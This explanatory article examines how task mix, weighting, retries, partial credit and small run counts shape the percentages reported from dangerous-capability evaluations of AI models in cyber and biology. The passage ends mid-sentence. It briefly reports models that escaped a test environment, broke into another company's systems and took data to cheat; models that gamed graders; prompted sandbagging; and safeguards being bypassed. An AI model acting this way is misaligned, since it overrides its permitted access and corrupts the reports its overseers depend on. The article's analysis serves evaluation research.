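# How the choice of test tasks shapes the percentages reported about dangerous AI capabilities

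## What a dangerous-capability percentage measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. The best-known ones concern hacking and biology. Governments, AI companies and independent groups run them, and most people see only one figure from each, called the headline number. It may be a success rate, such as 73%, or a ratio, such as "four times more accurate".

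Two headline results from February 2026 seem to conflict but can both be true. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times more accurate on biology problems than novices with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference between novices with and without AI in completing a laboratory workflow. Reconciling the two requires some knowledge of what goes into such results, starting with who produces them.

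### Who produces the figures and who acts on them

Developers test their own models and publish the results in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that accompany a release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, compares the model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) with that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The British government has its own testing body, the AI Security Institute. It began evaluating models in November 2023 and had covered more than 30 systems by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Until then it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Private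 security companies also run tests, as in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and so do research groups. Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, produced the 4.16 figure, and a group called Active Site ran the laboratory trial.

None of these evaluators is fully independent of the AI industry. Developers test their own models. AISI depends on the companies for early access to models and often cannot fine-tune them (train them further), so its scores may be lower than a determined attacker could get. Active Site's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body that advised on the study's design but had no authority over it.

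Governments and companies both act on the results. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI's findings inform policy decisions, joint work with developers on safeguards, and contact with national security partners, and help companies decide how to release a model. The government's press release for the same report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, promised "hard numbers".

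A test result can quickly lead to public advice. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), dated 1 December, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a changed "risk calculus for all organisations" in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). By 2 December, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) had relayed the agency's message that organisations must reassess their resilience.

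A company may use a test result to help decide which safety rules apply to a model. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own trials with novices contributed to its decision to place Claude Opus 4 under a stricter regime, AI Safety Level 3. Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark and was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Outsiders do not always accept a developer's reading of its own evidence. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start a programme of more than $100 million to secure critical software, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which compiles the public evidence, cites sceptics who pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber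 benchmarks.

### Four kinds of test

Most figures a general reader will see come from question sets, capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges or trials with human participants, and a success means something different in each.

A question set is the simplest kind of test. AISI has one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions about topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Each answer that the grader accepts counts as one success. The grader is often another AI model, and AISI says it is still working on how to check these graders' quality.

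On some question sets, accuracy counts only fully correct answers. In several sets that Zhang and colleagues used, each question had four to ten statements, and an answer had to pick out exactly the true ones. Flipping a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024. A model can therefore score low on such a set despite having a fair amount of partial knowledge. AISI also sets longer written tasks, such as producing a full laboratory protocol, which AI judges score from 1 to 10. A score below five means that the protocol lacks something essential, so success on these tasks means reaching a cut-off score.

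A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking exercise. The target system contains a short piece of text, the flag, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to reach it. Each retrieved flag counts as one success, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work, but a model that gets most of the way gets no credit. AISI sorts its tasks into four levels by the experience a human would need, and the top level, expert, corresponds to at least ten years in the field. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on expert tasks. AISI cautions that even these tasks test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines.

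Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks meant to test the whole chain. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the entire network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. A run counts as a success only if the model completes the takeover, but AISI also reports the average number of steps reached, which includes partial progress in failed runs. In the newer range, Zero Energy, AISI strengthened the security controls and planted no route to the goal, so a model must also find a route that the designers had not prepared.

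Trials with human participants measure how often people succeed at a task. Researchers give AI to one group and only the internet to another, then compare the groups' success rates. The difference AI makes is called uplift. The tasks vary a great deal. Zhang and colleagues mostly counted correct answers, while AISI's trial counted feasible written protocols. Hong and colleagues counted physical results. Their participants had to complete three laboratory tasks, and staff measured the samples against fixed thresholds without knowing which group had produced them. These measures are not interchangeable. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that AISI's trial was evidence about writing a protocol, not about producing anything with it.

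### The sum behind the number

Nearly all of these results have the same general form:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, p_i(c), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

The score $S$ is a sum over the $n$ tasks in the suite. Each task contributes its weight $w_i$ multiplied by $p_i(c)$, the success rate on that task under the test conditions $c$.

In the Trends Report, AISI usually gives a model ten attempts at each task. Three successes in ten attempts give a success rate of 0.3. The score is the average of the success rates, with every task weighted equally. A model that always solves one of two tasks and never solves the other scores 50%, as does a model that solves each half the time, though the difference would matter to an attacker.

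A cyber range is the case where $n = 1$. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. That 100% measures how reliably the model beats one network, not the share of networks it could beat. A trial with people needs the sum twice, once for each group, and its headline number compares the two scores.

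Evaluators choose every term in the sum, including the tasks and their weights, and the headline percentage shows none of these choices. By summer 2025, two models had scored above 60% on AISI's tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, but that score covers 11 of the 20 evaluations in the full benchmark. Weights also affect the percentage, even when they aren't stated. Irregular reports that on one of its suites, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. Weighting the four levels equally gives an average of 33%, while averaging only the first three gives 44%.

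The definition of success is a choice too. Irregular found that the model solved 20 of the 22 challenges in another suite "at least once", which is a more generous standard than an average over runs. The conditions include the token budget (the amount of text the model may read and write in one run) and the scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and lets it work in steps). AISI once raised a model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points just by improving the scaffold. A claim that a model is "better" also needs a comparison, such as an earlier model, a group of PhD holders or a novice with a search engine.

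AISI calculates its error bars from the spread of success rates across tasks, so they indicate how much the average might change with a different sample of similar tasks. They do not account for changes in the budget, the weighting or the kind of task.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a good example of a result reported with the test choices it depends on, which headlines would usually omit. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, given AISI's own test setup, 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks that resemble those in AISI's suite.

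### Capability in a test and risk in the world

Even when reported with all its conditions, a score measures only capability, meaning what a model, or a person using it, managed to do in a test. Real-world risk also depends on who attempts harm, which safeguards they meet, and how well the target defends itself.

CSIS uses a metaphor of ladders and gates to explain how risk depends on who uses the model. A gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is the actor's resources, such as money, expertise, materials or access. AI can add rungs, but how much they matter depends on how many the actor already has and how many are still missing. For example, a model may help someone design an experiment without supplying the materials for it. The same score therefore implies different risks for a novice and a well-equipped laboratory,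 and CSIS wants evaluators to specify the actor, the harmful outcome and the obstacles that would remain.

Many of the people who would misuse a model first have to get past its safeguards. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and says the results do not reflect how the models perform with the safeguards on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes stricter limits for accounts that the company considers higher-risk. But the 91.5% figure also depends on which requests were included in the tests, and a real attacker can keep trying. By late 2025 AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. This took ten minutes of an expert's time for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

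The targets in these tests are also easier than many real ones. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's success there only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access to them. Zero Energy is a harder network, but no security team was watching it, and Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave the model a head start.

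The attacks defenders see track test scores only loosely. In early November 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software vendors were finding vulnerabilities at a surging rate, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks climb since September. The agency said the attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, and that their costs had fallen largely because hacking software was easy to get and could run on cheap open models or illegally resold access. The strongest model's top score would have been a poor guide to these attacks.

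The actor can also be an AI model. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment. They broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The harm happened outside the tasks the evaluation was meant to score.

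## How the mix of easy and hard tasks sets the average

A model's average score depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks, even when its abilities stay the same. Suppose an evaluator sorts a suite of hacking tasks into four tiers, and a model solves 90% of the tasks in the easiest tier, 50% in the second, 20% in the third and 5% in the hardest. If each tier holds a quarter of the tasks, the model scores 41%. If the tiers hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the tasks, from easiest to hardest, it scores 55.5% (0.4 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 5). If those shares are reversed, it scores 27%.

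Now take a second model that does better in every tier, with 95%, 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Share of tasks, easiest tier to hardest | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 55.5% | 63% |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 41% | 49% |
| 10 / 20 / 30 / 40 | 27% | 34.5% |

On any given mix the second model wins, here by 7.5 points each time. But suppose one evaluator tests the first model on the easy mix and another tests the second model on the hard mix. The published scores are then 55.5% and 34.5%, and the better model looks much worse. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Splitting the gap in two shows where it comes from:

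$$34.5 - 55.5 = \underbrace{(34.5 - 27)}_{\text{better model}} + \underbrace{(27 - 55.5)}_{\text{harder mix}} = 7.5 - 28.5 = -21$$

The change of mix moves the score nearly four times as far as the change of model.

Giving both models the same suite prevents the reversal if one of them is ahead in every tier. Otherwise, which model scores higher overall still depends on the mix. A third model that scores 99%, 55%, 15% and 2% across the tiers is stronger than the first on easy tasks and weaker on hard ones. It beats the first model on the easy mix, 59.3% to 55.5%, and loses on the hard mix, 26.2% to 27%. If the evaluator publishes the tier scores, readers can recompute the average for whatever mix they care about.

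### AISI's four tiers

AISI publishes tier scores for its capture-the-flag tasks, using four levels of human experience called technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, equates apprentice with roughly one to three years in cybersecurity and practitioner with three to ten. In the Trends Report seven months earlier, AISI had described apprentice level as less than one year. This change in the published definition matters when comparing apprentice scores across the two publications.

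According to AISI, the best models' success rate on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% in 2025. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but a year later AISI reported a 73% success rate on expert tasks for Claude Mythos Preview. The same model completed more than 85% of apprentice tasks, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*. The gap would probably have been wider with equal token limits, since AISI allowed 20 times as many tokens on expert tasks as on apprentice ones.

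AISI published the 73% figure without saying how many expert tasks it was based on. The July post gives counts by tier for the 70 tasks that AISI uses for comparisons with older models: 18 technical non-expert, 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and 8 expert. The full suite has 96 tasks, and the post does not break down the other 26 by tier.

If Mythos Preview faced only the eight expert tasks in the subset, with five runs at each, then 29 successes in 40 runs would round to 73%, and each task would account for 12.5 percentage points. If all 26 of the remaining tasks were also expert-level, the tier would hold 34 tasks, and each would account for about 3 points. The 73% would then depend much less on any single task. Readers of the April result could not tell which case was closer to the truth.

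The subset also leans towards easier tasks, with 61% in the two lower tiers. The first invented model would score 47% on that mix.

One of AISI's comparisons doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), performed about as well on the 70 tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. AISI found that this held in all four tiers, so weighting the tiers differently wouldn't change the result. The kind of task still mattered, because on the cyber range "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it.

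### When a suite runs out of hard tasks

By May 2026 the capture-the-flag suite was close to saturation, the point at which models score so high that a test no longer separates them. Only six of its tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. AISI reported that, even with a tight limit on tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer estimate how long a task would have to be before the models started failing.

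At that stage a high average reflects the suite as much as the model. Two models that both solve nearly everything will get nearly the same score, however much they differ on harder tasks. This partly explains the dispute over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks on which the two had looked equal were close to saturated, and that newer, harder ones showed a difference between them. Some of the comparisons had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5.

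AISI's harder tests have not stayed hard for long either. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10. By summer, four publicly released closed models had completed it at least once, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

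In the newest result, from Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, according to AISI, whereas GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". The test consists of one network, with no easier or harder tasks to spread the results out, so a model that falls just short of completing it can score 0% and a slightly better one can score close to 100%. The jump from 0% to 100% between models may therefore reflect either a small improvement in ability or an enormous one.

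### How suites come to be hard or easy

A suite's difficulty partly reflects how its designers picked the tasks. They often want tasks that current models fail, because a test that models already pass leaves no room to measure progress. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, studied the production records of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark for AI agents. They sorted 555 rejected task submissions by the main reason for rejection, and the most common reason was that the task was too easy. Rejecting easy tasks lowers models' scores at launch. In the extreme case, where designers drop every task that the best current model solves, that model scores 0% whether the remaining tasks are slightly or far beyond its ability.

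Automatic grading also shapes which tasks are selected. Because flags need no human judge, an evaluator can run many tasks many times with little effort, and public hacking competitions supply such tasks ready-made. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) describe several drawbacks of this approach in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*. Evaluators have repeatedly used challenges from one well-known competition, CSAW, although some of them have little to do with security, including one that is essentially a maze search. A model that solves such challenges raises its cyber score without showing any dangerous skill.

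Competition tasks may also be in a model's training data. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that was supposed to extract a flag from a file. Without opening the file, it wrote out a command together with the file's correct contents, then submitted the right flag. Automatic graders can also reward shortcuts. Another system, which had to output text identical to a certain file, deleted the file and output nothing, earning a nearly perfect score. Both tasks were much easier than their designers intended.

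Suites get harder again when evaluators remove the tasks that models can already do reliably. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI mostly runs only the top, "Professional" tier of its capture-the-flag set. If the evaluator in the invented example dropped the easiest tier and weighted the other three equally, the first model's score would fall from 41% to 25%, and the second model would score 33%. Anyone who compared that 33% with the first model's old score of 41% would wrongly conclude that models had got worse. AISI's fixed subset of 70 tasks avoids this problem because old and new models attempt the same tasks.

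Scores reported by difficulty tier can also change when the tasks change. Before April 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* cited results from the security company Irregular in which success on "hard" tasks had risen from near zero to roughly 60%. Yet GPT-6 Astra, a later and stronger model, scored only 39% on the hard challenges in one of Irregular's suites. The most likely explanation is that the two sets of hard tasks were different.

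The labels are partly guesswork, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It also warns that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. Timing people can mislead too. Some benchmark designers measure difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve a challenge, but Gekker and colleagues point out that some cryptography challenges take long only because a computer has to try a huge number of possibilities, even if the team understood the solution at once.

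### Broken tasks that look hard

A task that no model solves may be broken. The Terminal-Bench records contained 125 tasks that no model had passed without cheating, and Lue Chee Lip and colleagues checked each one in a fixed order. They excluded 14 tasks because the task author's own solution failed, 8 because technical breakdowns accounted for at least half of the failures, 4 because there was evidence that the only way to pass was to cheat the grader, and 21 because there was too little evidence that anyone could solve them. That left 78 tasks.

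A task can score 0% because models failed it or because the attempts crashed. On one task, models failed all 33 attempts, usually after doing a lot of work, and the author's solution passed. On another, all 18 attempts crashed before the model had done anything substantial. Only the first result is evidence about what models can do. Even the 78 remaining tasks may not all be fair, since 53 of them had only one recorded run of the author's solution.

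Broken or impossible tasks lower the highest score that any model could reach. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real software vulnerabilities, a model must use each one to run code of its choice on the target. The benchmark's designers told Epoch AI that only an estimated 60–70% of the vulnerabilities permit this, so Epoch AI treats 65% of the tasks, about 584, as the maximum. A model that succeeded on 292 tasks would complete 33% of all the tasks but 50% of that maximum. For CyberGym, another benchmark, Epoch AI set the maximum at 95% because about one task in 20 had too vague a description, and it suspects the true maximum is lower.

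A suite can contain leaked and gameable tasks, which make models look more capable, as well as broken tasks, which make them look less capable, and the two errors do not cancel out neatly.

### One model, many scores

Mythos Preview shows how far scores can diverge when the tasks come from different places.

| Test | Where the tasks come from | Mythos Preview's result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
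| SCONE-Bench | 405 smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 | 100% | Epoch AI |
| AISI apprentice tasks | self-contained exercises for people early in a security career | over 85% | UC Today |
| AISI expert tasks | self-contained exercises for people with ten or more years' experience | 73% | AISI |
| The Last Ones | one simulated company network | 30% (3 of 10 runs) | AISI |
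| CyScenarioBench | end-to-end attack scenarios developed by Irregular | 29.2% | Epoch AI |
| Cooling Tower | one simulated network with industrial equipment | no completed run | AISI |

A press release could truthfully report that the model exploited every vulnerability it faced, or that it failed at seven out of ten end-to-end attacks. The rows also differ in how many attempts the model had and what counted as success. SCONE-Bench, for instance, gives credit if any of eight attempts works. But the scores are roughly what we would expect given where the tasks came from. They are highest on isolated weaknesses, including ones that real attackers have already exploited, and lowest on tasks where the model must combine many steps.

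Interpreting a failed test requires knowing where the model failed. Cooling Tower tests attacks on industrial systems, but AISI reported that Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result provides little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The later version of the model completed the test in 3 of 10 attempts.

A single task can also have easy and hard parts. ExploitBench contains 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser, and it gives credit for each milestone on the way to a full exploit. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32%. UK AISI and CAISI found that it produced a full exploit on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models averaged 20, so its entire score came from the lower milestones. Two models could get the same score if one made some progress on every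 task and the other finished a third of the tasks and made no progress on the rest.

### Scores from part of a suite

Evaluators may also report results for only some of their tasks. AISI's self-replication score, for example, covers 11 of 20 evaluations. In the opening summary of its Trends Report, AISI says that this score rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but does not mention that it leaves out some evaluations.

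The rise is a fair comparison, since it tracks the same 11 evaluations over time. The level is less certain, because a 60% average on those 11 is consistent with an average over all 20 of anywhere from 33% (if models scored zero on the other nine) to 78% (if they scored 100%).

A model's average score across stages can also be much higher than its chance of completing all of them. AISI found that the top models were best at the early stages of self-replication, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled with later ones, such as keeping access to the computers they had copied themselves to. A real attempt would need every stage to work. Suppose a model succeeds at four stages 90%, 80%, 40% and 30% of the time. Its average is 60%, but if the stages are independent, its chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 9%. The tasks are also simplified versions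 of the real ones, and AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try.

Other published results use subsets too. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 environments in CVE-Bench, a set of web applications with known weaknesses. Evaluators may have good reasons to leave tasks out, including faults in the tasks. Readers need to know whether the evaluator chose which tasks to drop before or after seeing the scores, because choosing afterwards makes it possible to steer the result.

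### What easy and hard tests can show

Evaluators use easy and hard tests to answer different questions, and a good evaluation may need both. Agreeing on a standard mix may therefore not be enough.

An easy test can rule danger out, because a model that can't do a basic step required by every serious attack can't carry out a serious attack. Passing is weak evidence of danger, since many harmless models can also do the basics. A hard test can show that a model is dangerous if the model completes something close to a real attack, but a model that fails might still be capable of somewhat easier attacks.

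Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones pass an easy test. Failing it divides the odds that a model is dangerous by 40, because 40% of harmless models fail but only 1% of dangerous ones do. Passing it multiplies the odds by only 1.65. Now suppose 50% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones pass a hard test. Passing it multiplies the odds by 50, while failing it only about halves them.

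Failing a hard test is weak evidence that a model is safe to release. Kimi K3, for example, achieved no full exploits on ExploitBench, but it took over the whole network in The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it a way in.

Both arguments depend on assumptions that can fail. Failing an easy test rules out danger only if the model cannot cause harm without the step being tested and the evaluator has got the model's best effort. A capable model could still fail because the software around it is weak or because it underperforms deliberately. AISI confirmed that models can underperform subtly when told to, though by late 2025 it had seen no evidence of a model trying to do so unprompted. Passing a hard test shows danger only if the model could not have passed in an easier way than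 the designers intended. Gekker and colleagues therefore want designers to map out every kind of output that would pass.

Hard tests also give little warning, because a model may score zero until it is already dangerous. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend including some tasks below the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, so that evaluators can see a model approaching that level. They also want evaluators to set the level while designing the test, so that nobody argues about it after the results are in.

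The success rate at which a model becomes dangerous depends on the attack. Gekker and colleagues say that whether a model that succeeds at 5% of tasks is dangerous "is a threat-model specific question". In their example of insiders attacking critical infrastructure, they set the danger level at a 10% success rate. A method that works one time in 20 would be of little use to someone with a single chance against a closely monitored target, but a criminal who could try it on 100 unrelated companies would have a better than 99% chance of breaking into at least one.

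## What is counted, and out of how many

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, a 32-step range, in 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 steps. It never completed Cooling Tower, AISI's only other range at the time. One could accurately report that the model completed The Last Ones, succeeded in 30% of its attempts at that range, got through 69% of the steps on average, or completed one of AISI's two ranges.

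A month later, AISI reported 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 on the two ranges for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model.

| What is counted | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges completed at least once | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Completed runs of The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (30%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Completed runs of both ranges together | 3 of 20 (15%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

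For the earlier checkpoint's record on Cooling Tower, the bottom row uses 0 of 10, the figure Epoch AI gives for every model except the later checkpoint.

The Decoder's headline, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, matches the top row. The article includes the other counts, but someone who read only the headline would not know that 11 of the 20 runs failed.

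The choice of count also affects how large the gap between two models looks. Claude Opus 4.6, the runner-up in April, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged about 38% more steps and completed three runs.

It can even decide whether a result makes it into later analyses. Epoch AI built an index of cyber skill that scores ranges by average steps, and it had to leave out the later checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower because AISI had published only the number of completed runs. (Confusingly, Epoch AI calls this checkpoint the "April" version, because Anthropic gave it to partners on 7 April. AISI's April post is about the earlier one.)

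### One attempt or several

The 30% is an average success rate per run, often written pass@1. An evaluator can instead ask whether the model succeeds at least once in $k$ runs, written pass@$k$. If each run succeeds with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, this is one minus the chance that all $k$ runs fail:

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Success rate per run | 5 runs | 10 runs | 16 runs |
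|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 56% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 60% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Evaluators use different values of $k$. AISI reports averages per run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI runs each capture-the-flag exercise 16 times and reports pass@12, and it reports pass@16 on its 15 internal cyber ranges. A model that solves a range in only 1 of 20 tries on average would still pass it 56% of the time under pass@16.

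The per-run rate is the relevant one for an attacker with a single chance. Pass@$k$ suits an attacker who can easily start over, but few real attackers can do so quite as easily as the test allows. Each test run starts on a fresh copy of the network, whereas a failed attack on a real network may alert the defenders or use up a stolen password. Retrying would then help less than the formula predicts.

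Ten full-length runs also use ten times as much compute as one. Splitting a fixed compute budget between shorter attempts avoids this increase, but McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that it helped least on tasks such as attacking a network, where the model has to work in a persistent software environment.

The formula doesn't work for an average over many tasks, because models with the same average can gain very different amounts from retries. With ten attempts per task, a model that solves every task 30% of the time would solve about 97% of them, while one that always solves three tasks in ten and never the other seven would stay at 30%. Readers need the results for each task to tell which kind of model was tested.

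McFadyen and colleagues report these two aspects separately. They ran each task five times and counted it as within a model's reach if the model succeeded at least twice, to rule out lucky one-off successes. A task that a model solves 30% of the time would count as within reach in 47% of such tests. They then defined reliability as the share of successful runs on the tasks within reach. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, newer models did better on both measures.

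The reliability figure is easy to misread, because each model has its own set of tasks within reach. Suppose an old model reaches 20 tasks and solves them 90% of the time. A new model solves the same 20 tasks 95% of the time, and also reaches 20 harder ones that it solves 50% of the time. The new model is better on both sets of tasks, yet its reliability is 72.5%, lower than the old model's 90%.

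A single run can also contain many attempts. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run and counted the run as a success if any of them was right. On five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, this raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points compared with counting only the first answer. This seems a fair way to score hacking, since an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked. But a novice who asks a biology question may be unable to tell the right answer from the wrong ones. In that case the first or last answer is a better guide to what the novice would get, and scoring that way lowered success rates on most of the five benchmarks.

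### Partial credit and long chains

The average of 22 steps includes the three complete runs, which account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps. The seven failed runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, so they typically got past the halfway point. The 30% figure counts these runs as zero, which understates the potential harm, because an intruder who gets halfway through a company's network may already have found data worth stealing. The 69% figure overstates progress if it is read as the share of the network an intruder controls, because it gives a reconnaissance step as much weight as the final takeover.

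Some simple arithmetic connects the two figures. Suppose that the steps come in a fixed order, that the model has the same chance $q$ of completing each one, and that the steps are independent. To finish 30% of its runs, it needs

$$q^{32} = 0.30, \qquad q = 0.30^{1/32} \approx 0.963$$

On long tasks, a small improvement in per-step reliability can look like a large gain in capability. A model that fails 70% of the time end to end may be succeeding at 96.3% of the individual steps it attempts. Raising that to 98.4% would double the completion rate to 60%, the rate the later checkpoint achieved.

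The same assumptions also predict the average number of steps. A run gets credit for step $j$ only if it completes the first $j$ steps, which happens with probability $q^j$, so the average is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{32} q^j = \frac{q(1-q^{32})}{1-q} \approx 18$$

AISI observed 22 steps. Choosing $q$ to match that number gives about 97.6% per step, at which rate the model should have finished about 46% of its runs. With only ten runs, chance could explain the mismatch. But the assumptions are doubtful anyway, since some steps are surely harder than others. In its July tests, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If the hardest steps come late in the chain, failed runs will get further than the formula predicts. The 96.3% is therefore only a rough guide to how reliable a model has to be over a long attack.

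### How much ten runs can show

If AISI repeated the ten runs, it might well get two successes, or five. One standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of runs, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval is about 11% to 60%. An attacker with five independent attempts would succeed at least once 44% of the time if the true success rate were 11%, and 99% of the time if it were 60%.

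The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable with so few runs. For 0 successes in 10, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though ten failures don't prove that success is impossible. The Wilson interval is 0% to 28%, so the earlier checkpoint's failures on Cooling Tower are compatible with a true success rate of one in four. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the familiar formula for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

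The later checkpoint's 6 in 10 has an interval of 31% to 83%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier checkpoint's. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The doubling from 30% to 60% is therefore weak evidence of improvement on its own, though the increase from 0 to 3 successes on Cooling Tower adds some support.

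In AISI's charts of steps completed on The Last Ones, the shaded bands show the range from the worst run to the best, not a confidence interval. More runs can widen this band but never narrow it, whereas they would usually narrow a confidence interval. The number of runs also differs between models. At the full token budget, AISI ran Mythos Preview ten times and Claude Sonnet 4.5 five times.

More runs would narrow the interval, but slowly. With 12 successes in 40 runs, the Wilson interval would still stretch from 18% to 45%. AISI put the cost of a full-length run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, so quadrupling the runs for every model would be expensive. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced a tool that keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough.

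If 300 of 1,000 runs succeeded, the interval would shrink to 27–33%, but it would still apply only to The Last Ones. The earlier checkpoint's results differ a lot between two networks that the same institute built.

For a suite of $n$ tasks with $k$ runs each, the uncertainty of the average score has two parts:

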